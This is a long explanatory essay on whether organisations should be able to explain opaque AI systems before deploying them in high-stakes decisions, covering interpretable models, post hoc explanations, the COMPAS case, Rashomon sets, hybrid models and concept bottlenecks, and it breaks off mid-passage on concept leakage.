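# Explainability as a condition for deploying opaque AI systems

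## Opaque systems, explanations and the proposed condition

An AI system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, which patients are in danger and who is likely to commit another crime. Many of these systems do well in tests, although not even their developers can explain how they produced a particular output. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed that, where mistakes would have serious consequences, organisations should be able to explain a system before deploying it. How strict this condition is depends on why the system is opaque, what counts as an explanation and who needs one.

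### Complexity and secrecy

A system can be opaque because it is too complex to understand or because someone keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box in either case. Neural networks are the usual example of complexity. A network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can take millions of these multiplications. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin reads its documentation as showing that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

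Publishing a model removes secrecy but not complexity, since a person who has every weight of a large network still cannot follow how it works. Organisations have some control over both. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that whoever deploys an inscrutable model chose it over others. Organisations that withhold a formula usually cite trade secrecy or the fear that people will game it; New York City's school officials cite both for their admissions lottery. The two legal scholars think these reasons justify much less secrecy than organisations claim. People can game a formula only if they can easily change something that raises their score without making them more eligible. A loan applicant who pays off debts after learning that they count against her isn't gaming the formula, because she has become a better risk.

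Opacity also depends on who is asking. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats it as a relation between a person and a system and separates three degrees. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a credit card. Under shallow opacity, the bank could find out why but does not tell the applicant. Under standard opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know why, and under deep opacity, no analyst could find out. All three look the same to the applicant, but a decision by the bank to explain the refusal would end only shallow opacity.

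### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. One example is a lender's scorecard that adds points for steady income and subtracts them for missed payments, where those points are the reasons for the score. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Fidelity is always an issue for post hoc explanations but not for the scorecard, because explaining the scorecard means stating the computation itself.

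Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output. A common kind, the counterfactual, names a change to the input that would have reversed the result. In Rudin's example, a refused borrower would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many cases. One example is what *Methods Overview* calls permutation feature importance, which an analyst measures by shuffling the values of one feature, such as income, across a dataset and recording how much the model's error grows. Because the result is an average, income can matter a great deal to a credit model overall and play almost no part in one person's refusal.

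The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A person can understand a small decision tree as a whole, but can only inspect a huge list of rules one rule at a time, and *Methods Overview* would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. The terms are also unsettled. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, list other researchers' competing definitions of interpretability and explainability in an appendix table. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, find no consensus even on what an explanation is. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and it found a formal definition of the goal in only 11% of them. The figure is rough, since the classifier agreed with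 the researchers on 88% of a small sample. A rule that required only "an explanation" would be equally vague.

### Three purposes

One reason to want an explanation of a system is to find its faults before anyone relies on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its highest-risk patients home. Because the model was readable,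 the team could find the rule and delete it.

An operator needs a way to judge the output at hand. The COMPAS score, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and could adjust for it.

A person affected by a decision may want to contest it. A borrower who learns that $1,000 less debt would have changed the result can check whether the lender recorded her debts correctly. If it did, she knows how much to pay off.

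An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which reflects the equipment used rather than the patient's health. A developer with a saliency map could spot that fault at once. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found in a mammogram. The map doesn't identify risk factors, help with the diagnosis or indicate what to do next.

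Counterfactuals show the problem from the applicant's side. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) contains a toy case of a 25-year-old with an income of €25,000. Three different changes would each flip the model's decision:

- an income of €65,000 at age 35
- an income of €80,000 at age 60
- the same €25,000 at age 70

All three explanations are true of the model, and whoever runs it can choose which to show. If the decision is a loan refusal, the applicant can do little with any of them, and nothing with the one that would require being 70. But a developer looking for faults would want that one, because it shows that age alone can turn a refusal into an approval.

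*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that post hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. That seems too strong for counterfactuals, which, according to *Methods Overview*, faithfully reflect the model's raw predictions. The toy case goes wrong because of what is selected, although every statement in it is accurate.

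An explanation's fidelity to the system matters more for some purposes than for others. For compliance and forensic work, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls for the system's true reasons and an account of the whole model. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a faithful explanation. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to answer the question a person is asking. Müller observes that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification, and a complete trace of the arithmetic would give them only causes.

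Explanation methods currently tend to serve developers' needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods; 52.9% named debugging among their goals and 8.8% named compliance with regulations. The sample is small and probably over-represents enthusiasts. Still, a condition aimed at accountability would rely on these methods for a purpose few respondents had used them for.

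### The older view of safety-critical systems

The idea that dangerous systems should be open to inspection predates today's explanation methods. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, summarised what it took to be a common view among engineers. According to MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but people can do further checks on a system they can inspect. The most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, but in the common view, reliability matters more than capability when failure can kill.

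Much of the argument comes from a 2009 work by Nusser, who wrote that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even when they are highly accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every possible input. MIRI contrasts neural networks with logic-based systems, whose knowledge people write out as explicit statements. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such systems meet a specification, as they have for flight controls and pacemakers, but this formal verification covers only the hazards that the designers thought to specify.

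MIRI's caveats to this view have held up better than the view itself. It noted that a logic-based system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that it is far from clear that 100,000 rules are easier to follow than 100,000 nodes. At least one can query the network for the probability it assigns to a given claim. MIRI also doubted that a method's family reliably predicts its transparency, and asked how much apparent transparency comes from the interface through which people inspect the system. An unclear interface on the USS *Vincennes* had already contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655.

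Current definitions take scale into account. Moshkovitz and colleagues require an interpretable model to stay within "human-scale complexity", so a rule list that exceeds this limit does not qualify. They also note that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. The older advice to prefer the transparent method can be followed only when such a method is available.

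### Four forms of the condition

The proposals differ on when an organisation may deploy an opaque system. A strict condition forbids opaque systems for a given kind of decision. A comparative condition permits an opaque system only if no interpretable model performs as well. An explanation-tool condition requires post hoc explanations that are good enough for the purpose. A compensating-safeguards condition requires testing, limits and oversight that make up for the missing explanation.

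Take a lender with two candidates, a scorecard that its staff can read and a neural network that nobody can follow.

| Condition | If the scorecard predicts as well | If the network predicts better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Lender must use the scorecard | Lender must use the scorecard |
| Comparative | Lender must use the scorecard | Lender may use the network |
| Explanation-tool | Lender may use the network with adequate explanations | Same |
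| Compensating-safeguards | Lender may use the network with adequate safeguards | Same |

When the network really is better, the strict condition makes lending decisions less accurate, because the scorecard turns away some people who would have repaid and accepts some who default. The pneumonia project also gave up some accuracy when the team chose logistic regression, a much simpler model, over a neural network. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, with 0.5 for guessing. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77; on another the gap was about 0.02. Both models had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this in the logistic regression by changing a single weight, and nobody could tell what else the network had learned. *Epistemic Compression*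 (2026) takes a similar position on high-stakes decisions in general and predicts that regulators will move towards it by 2031, though it acknowledges that its evidence covers only fields with published tests on unfamiliar data.

The comparative condition, which Rudin proposes for certain high-stakes decisions, depends on measuring whether a lender's neural network is more accurate than an interpretable scorecard. If it is, the condition doesn't require the lender to explain the network's decisions. Someone has to choose which borrowers to test the models on and how small a difference in accuracy to ignore. The lender also has to make an honest attempt to build a good scorecard, but it has a strong incentive not to if it wants to use the network.

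Under the explanation-tool condition, the lender may keep the network even when the scorecard matches it. Whether an explanation is "good enough" then depends on its purpose. Counterfactuals might satisfy refused applicants but leave a fault like the asthma rule hidden from the lender's own staff. In the European Union, the applicants' claim to an explanation has some legal backing. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" to the people affected.

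As compensating safeguards, the lender might test the network on later loans, cap the sums it can approve alone and have staff review refusals. These measures could reveal that the network is often wrong. Staff would reconsider a refused applicant's case, but the applicant might never be told the reason for the refusal.

All this assumes that the network is opaque because it is complex. If a vendor instead sold the lender a simple scorecard and kept the formula secret, much as with COMPAS, the comparative condition would be almost as severe as the strict one, because the same scorecard, if published, would be an interpretable model that performs equally well. The explanation-tool and compensating-safeguards conditions would let the vendor keep the formula secret.

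## Trying an interpretable model before an opaque one

Rudin defends the comparative condition by arguing that explaining an opaque model after training is a poor substitute for using a model people can read, and that an interpretable model would predict just as well for many high-stakes decisions. If the second claim is right, a lender or a court loses no accuracy by following the condition in those cases, so most of the dispute is about accuracy.

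### Rudin's two proposals

Part of her objection to post hoc explanations is that one that matched a model on every case would be a readable version of that model, so the organisation could use it and discard the original. If the model is too complex to read, any explanation of it must be wrong in some cases. This objection doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they don't imitate the whole model.

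Clerical mistakes are also more likely with complicated models. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

Rudin asks readers to consider "a possible mandate" that, for "certain high-stakes decisions", nobody may deploy a black box "when there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance". Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce black box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could then keep a neural network that was no better than a scorecard, but it would have to disclose this. Rudin thinks the weaker rule might have much the same effect as the mandate, because it would force organisations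 to try interpretable methods and expose them to criticism if they did so carelessly.

She also warns that a mandate that covered too much could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help, because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for a rule that fits on an index card. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

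### How to run the comparison

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. Before it fits any model, it should choose a measure of success, decide how large a difference in performance between models it will ignore, and keep some past loans out of training to stand in for future applicants. The lender also needs a baseline. If 90% of borrowers repay, a lender that approves everyone is right 90% of the time, so a model with 91% accuracy improves on that by only one percentage point.

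*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple, interpretable models such as linear models and decision trees, then moving through additive models towards more complex ones, so that analysts can see what each step adds.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case decides it. Older algorithms built such lists one rule at a time and often ended up with far more rules than necessary. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop, searches for the list that minimises

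$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A scoring system is a scorecard whose points are whole numbers. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and has two other one-point items. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the items and the points, although the scorecard looks like one a probation officer might have written.

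A generalised additive model is more flexible. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability *p*, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where β₀ is a constant, each *x* is a feature such as age or debt, and each *f* is a curve that the algorithm learns for that feature alone. Anyone can plot the curves and read off how much each feature contributed. A linear model would have to make the risk of reoffending change with age at a constant rate, whereas an additive model can let it fall and then level off. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. According to *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (2019), Lou and colleagues used additive models with such pairs to predict pneumonia risk. In a model of this kind, the asthma rule would be a single readable term with a negative value.

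The lender should also train an opaque model, even if it hopes never to deploy it. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes because they show roughly how much accuracy is achievable. Each candidate should be tuned with the same care, since an algorithm's settings can affect its performance more than the choice of algorithm does. Researchers who want their new method to look good have an incentive to tune competing methods poorly. Analysts must also keep the test cases out of the tuning. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) does this with nested cross-validation, which holds out each portion of the data in turn and tunes each model only on the rest.

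If the opaque model still performs better, the lender should check whether the gap is larger than the variation between held-out samples, and then try to close it. When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But the power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments led the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

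The pneumonia case shows how this procedure can mislead. Held-out patients with asthma from the same hospitals would also have received intensive care, so deleting the dangerous rule would make a model look less accurate on them. A lender or hospital that applies the comparative condition mechanically could therefore choose an opaque model because it kept a fault that someone had removed from the interpretable one.

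### COMPAS and a three-rule list

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used CORELS to predict who would face a new charge within two years. It produced this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
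3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The data covered 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other nine. The rule lists, which differed slightly from one round to the next, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by about two percentage points between rounds, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither is very accurate, since about 46% of the people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

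This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS in Broward County, but weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. The same experiment also tested random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and several other machine-learning methods, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, these methods were given the same coarse inputs as the rule lists, with age in brackets instead of years. A random forest with exact ages and more detailed records might have done better.

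The rule list didn't remove the racial disparity that had made COMPAS controversial. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although it doesn't use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because Black defendants in the data were, on average, younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes versus 2.6). Anyone can check that explanation against the rules. A readable list can still be unfair, but a defendant's lawyer can see from it that the argument should be about age and prior offences.

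### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If *L(f)* is the loss, or average error, of model *f*, and *f\** is the best model in a class *F*, then

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

where ε is the margin that counts as "nearly". The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 used "Rashomon effect" for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are many such models, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

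*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and several colleagues, makes this more precise. Suppose that every complex model has a simpler one within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Then a ball of radius δ centred on any complex model contains a simpler one. If ten of these balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least ten simpler models, all nearly as accurate as the best model, and a larger set has room for more balls.

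Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Two borrowers with identical applications can have different outcomes because one of them later loses his job. No model can predict this from the applications, so beyond a certain point extra complexity doesn't help, and many models end up about equally good. Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. When Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told him that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, Breiman took this for an exception.

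None of this guarantees that a particular lender will find a good scorecard. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, proves that simpler models exist, but only under certain assumptions. These might not hold for the lender's data, which might favour a few complex models that simple ones don't approximate closely enough. Even if a good simple model exists, it may be very hard to find, because searching for the best short rule list or scorecard is computationally difficult. A mathematically simpler model, such as a polynomial of lower degree, may also be no easier for a loan officer to read than the original.

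A large Rashomon set can also contain models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A borrower whom one model accepts and another rejects may object, because the loan then depends on which model the lender chooses.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Some of Rudin's best evidence comes from credit scoring. In 2018 FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the opaque entries. But she was on that team, and much of the other evidence also comes from her and her collaborators.

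Researchers outside that group have reached more mixed conclusions. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes a comparison of opaque and interpretable models on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of them, an interpretable model was as accurate as the opaque one. This supports the rule that organisations should try an interpretable model first, but for roughly three datasets in ten, choosing one meant losing some accuracy.

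How much performance is lost by using an interpretable model instead of an opaque one can depend on how performance is measured. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three opaque and four interpretable methods on two public-policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing, so that a school could tutor them. The other was to identify houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In each problem, staff could deal with only a quarter of the students or houses, so the researchers measured both accuracy over all cases and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct predictions among the cases the model ranked highest.

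| Problem and measure | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The opaque models are only negligibly more accurate overall. But for every 1,000 houses the assessors visit, the best opaque model would send them to about 70 more that meet the threshold, a difference the county would miss if it reported only overall accuracy. However, the only interpretable models tested were ordinary decision trees and linear and logistic regression, which Rudin would consider too weak for a fair comparison. Additive models and optimised rule lists were not tested, and either might have narrowed the gap.

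Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand interpretable models better. They asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output for a given student or house and to name the feature that mattered most to the model. Participants did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true. The tasks were short, and the researchers concede that the question about the most important feature confused some participants. Participants also didn't have to look for faults like the asthma rule, which the pneumonia team found with the help of a readable model. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that staff will understand a model because its type is considered readable.

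Work from 2026 suggests that the strongest models on tabular data are often collections of decision trees rather than neural networks. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* notes that large comparisons consistently rank tree ensembles as the strongest general-purpose methods. These include boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tables, and finds additive models competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports, however, that single decision trees typically cannot perform well on more complex real-world tables.

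Neural networks are catching up, however. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial* reports that TabPFN, a network pretrained so that it can be applied to new tables, has the best accuracy on small and medium-sized ones. That is hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 remark that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, unless the gains come mainly from tables with little noise. A ranking also doesn't show how far ahead the winner is, and a lender might reasonably ignore a lead of half a percentage point.

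*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of interpretable models, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. It compared them only with each other, so it doesn't settle whether they can match opaque models. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) usually did best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not indicate which one would be. Predicting default or rearrest is a task of this second kind, so an organisation that tries one interpretable method and finds it inferior has very little evidence that the others would be too.

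### Images, speech and free text

The argument is much weaker when the input is an image, a recording or free text. Unlike a column in a loan application, a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about a few pixels would be useless. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She adds in her 2025 essay that such problems contain little noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and that a better model can therefore keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. The Rashomon set may then be small and contain no simple model.

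Some noisy prediction problems have raw inputs such as pixels, however. One example is predicting from an X-ray whether a patient will be alive in five years. Many models may perform about equally well on this task without any of them being a scorecard, because a simple model that reads raw pixels cannot come close to their accuracy.

For images, Rudin redefines "interpretable". She describes a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The comparisons are part of the computation, and these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a person can follow only the last step, adding up the similarities, and not how the network measures them. Whether this satisfies the comparative condition depends on how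 much of the model a regulator expects people to follow.

Sometimes people can turn free text into a table and then fit an interpretable model to it. The team working with the manhole data, for example, built meaningful features from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. That isn't possible for a system that has to write text or hold a conversation. The comparative condition permits an opaque model in that case, because there is no interpretable model to compare it with.

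### Who should bear the burden of proof

Rudin originally proposed holding an organisation accountable for using a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. An outsider could prove a violation by building such a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, proposes a stricter rule: nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Rudin and her co-authors expect that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this standard.

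Almost no deployer could meet that standard if it were taken literally. CORELS comes closest to such a proof, because it certifies that no other rule list made from the conditions it was given performs better on the training data. But the certificate doesn't rule out a better scoring system or additive model, or a better rule list that uses a feature nobody thought to include. A regulator who insisted on full proof would turn the comparative condition into the strict one.

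Requiring evidence of a serious search would be more reasonable. The lender chose the network, holds the data and knows how hard it tried, so it should have to show which interpretable models it fitted, how it tuned them, and how well they did on held-out cases by a measure that reflects the actual decision. Cofone and Strandburg propose a similar approach to secrecy. They would presume in favour of disclosure when error rates differ greatly between social groups or errors fall mostly in one direction, and the organisation could try to rebut that presumption. They are mainly concerned with deliberate secrecy, but their reason also applies to the choice of model, since an organisation may prefer an opaque model because it benefits from the opacity.

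Outsiders also need a chance to build a better interpretable model. The three-rule list was possible because the news organisation ProPublica had published the Broward County data, and the additive credit model was possible because FICO let entrants in its competition use its records. Where privacy rules out publication, a regulator could keep a confidential test set and score rival models on it.

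The search costs money, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who can build good interpretable models. She replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This is more convincing for a court system than for a small lender, which might manage only the weaker duty to report. Even that duty would be useful. In King County, officials would see the opaque model's 0.85 beside the interpretable model's 0.78 and could decide whether 70 better-chosen inspections in every thousand justify using a model they cannot read.

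## Combining opaque models with interpretable ones

An organisation whose opaque model outperforms its interpretable one can sometimes use both. It might add their outputs, give each model different cases, have the opaque model output named features that a simpler model then uses, or keep the opaque model out of live decisions and use it to help improve the interpretable one. People can follow some of the process in all four designs, but the part they can follow doesn't always determine the decision.

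### An interpretable base with an opaque correction

Suppose a lender fits a scorecard *g* and then trains a neural network *r* to predict what the scorecard gets wrong. Both receive the application *x*, and the lender adds their outputs:

$$\text{score}(x) = g(x) + r(x)$$

The lender can explain *g(x)* completely but cannot explain *r(x)*. It knows how large *r(x)* is, so it can tell how much of the score is unexplained.

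A small correction can still change a decision. Suppose the score is the log-odds of default, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20%. The scorecard puts one applicant at 15%. The network adds 0.5 to her log-odds, which raises the estimate to about 22.5%, so the lender refuses her even though the scorecard alone would have approved her. The same correction moves another applicant from 5% to 8% and does not change the decision. The lender should therefore count how often the correction changes a decision, as well as measure its average size.

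It could also cap the correction. If *r* must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, it can change the outcome only for applicants whom the scorecard puts between about 13% and 29%, and the scorecard alone determines the outcome for everyone else. However, a tight cap limits how much accuracy the network can add.

When an opaque model corrects an interpretable one, a correction with no size limit can outweigh the interpretable model's output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses similar models, whose final step receives both readable features and an unrestricted summary of the raw input. When such a model is restricted to the readable features, its performance can drop substantially.

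An opaque correction can also bring back a fault that was deliberately removed from the readable model. If the pneumonia team had deleted the asthma rule from its readable model and then trained an opaque correction on the same patients, the correction would probably have relearned the rule, because it learns from cases where the edited model's predictions differ from the data. Anyone who inspected only the readable model would have thought the fault was gone.

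### Routing cases between two models

In a routing system, each case goes first to a set of readable rules. If a rule covers the case, that rule determines the outcome; otherwise the opaque model does. The explanation for a covered case is complete, because the rule is the whole computation. For the remaining cases, the organisation can say only that no rule applied.

Suppose a lender's rules cover 70% of applications and are right about 88% of those, while a neural network is right about 90% of the rest. The overall accuracy is

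$$0.7 \times 88\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 88.6\%$$

and the lender can explain 70% of its decisions. To know what this costs, it also has to test the network on the cases the rules cover. If the network is right about 88% of those too, the explanations cost nothing. If it is right about 93% of them, it would have scored 92.1% on its own, and the lender is giving up 3.5 percentage points.

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, built systems of this kind and defined a system's "transparency" as the share of cases that its interpretable part decides. Their method needs only the black box's outputs, so it also works with a model that a vendor keeps secret. One of their tasks was to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules decided 71.6% of the cases, and the combined system was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the black box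 alone. On a survey about young people's exposure to violence, two rules decided 80% of the cases, and the system predicted delinquency with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the black box. On two other datasets, one about accepting coupons and one about police frisking people in New York, accuracy fell steadily as the interpretable part decided more cases.

The census result is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary decision tree in the same experiments also reached 85.0% accuracy and classified every case. The tree was larger than two rules, but it had fewer than 30 end points, so a patient person could have followed it.

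Both census rules also predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the black box. Similarly, a lender whose rules recognised only safe borrowers could truthfully report that it can explain 72% of its decisions while being unable to explain any refusal. The share of explained decisions is therefore informative only if the lender reports it separately for approvals and refusals.

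Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapted the CORELS rule-list algorithm so that an organisation can set a minimum share of cases for the rules to cover. The organisation can either train the black box first and then look for rules that correct some of its mistakes, or fit the rules first and then train the black box with extra weight on the cases they don't cover. The extra weight made the black box up to 2.27 percentage points more accurate on the cases it handled. But the largest gain came when the black box handled only about 5% of cases, so it added only about 0.1 points to the accuracy of the whole system.

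In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, the rules made more errors on all three datasets as the share of cases they had to handle rose. Ferry and colleagues also derive a theoretical "sweet spot", a share at which the combination might outperform the black box alone because simple rules are less likely to fit noise. They warn that their bound is too loose to locate that point in practice.

A reasonable defence of routing is that it effectively applies the comparative condition to groups of cases instead of to the whole system, since the opaque model handles only the cases where the rules do worse. However, this leaves the hard cases to the opaque model. A borrower with an unusual work history or conflicting records is more likely than others to be refused by mistake, and less likely to learn why.

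### Named intermediate concepts

Neither design helps much when the input is an image. A concept bottleneck model instead divides the task in two. One model, *h*, turns the image *x* into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second, *f*, makes the prediction from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The concepts were ten features that radiologists had recorded for the training images, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A doctor can see which features the model found. If she thinks a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change its score and see how the grade changes.

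How the model detects a bone spur remains opaque. In the knee system, the second step was also a small neural network, so a doctor could try different scores but could not see directly how the scores determined the grade. Koh and colleagues used a simple linear model for the second step in their other task, identifying 200 bird species from features such as wing colour.

The concept models lost little or no accuracy on X-rays. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the two best versions had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On birds, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of images and the standard network 17.5%. The concept models did better than the standard network when the researchers trained them with each species against one kind of scenery and then swapped the scenery in the test. They got 48% to 50% wrong, compared with 63% for the standard network,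 apparently because they relied less on the background. The main drawback of concept models is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training images.

An eye-scan system tested at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London has a similar structure. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes its two networks. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into several possible maps of its tissues, and the second uses the maps to estimate the probabilities of different diagnoses and referral decisions. After training on 14,884 scans, the system gave referral advice at least as good as that of experts across a range of sight-threatening diseases.

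A doctor can compare a tissue map with the scan and notice if the system has misread the anatomy. But the second stage is a neural network too, so she can't tell from the map why the system recommends an urgent referral. Dividing the system into two stages also let De Fauw and colleagues adapt it to a different type of scanner much more quickly.

### When concepts carry hidden information

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Someone reading that score would think it was only about age.

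Leakage is possible because concept scores are usually decimals. A yes-or-no label for "bone spur" conveys only whether a spur is present, but the second model can learn to treat scores of 0.91 and 0.93 differently. If developers train both models together, training favours any hidden code of this kind that improves the final prediction.

Accuracy figures don't reveal the problem, since leakage tends to raise them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that any model could achieve from the true concepts:

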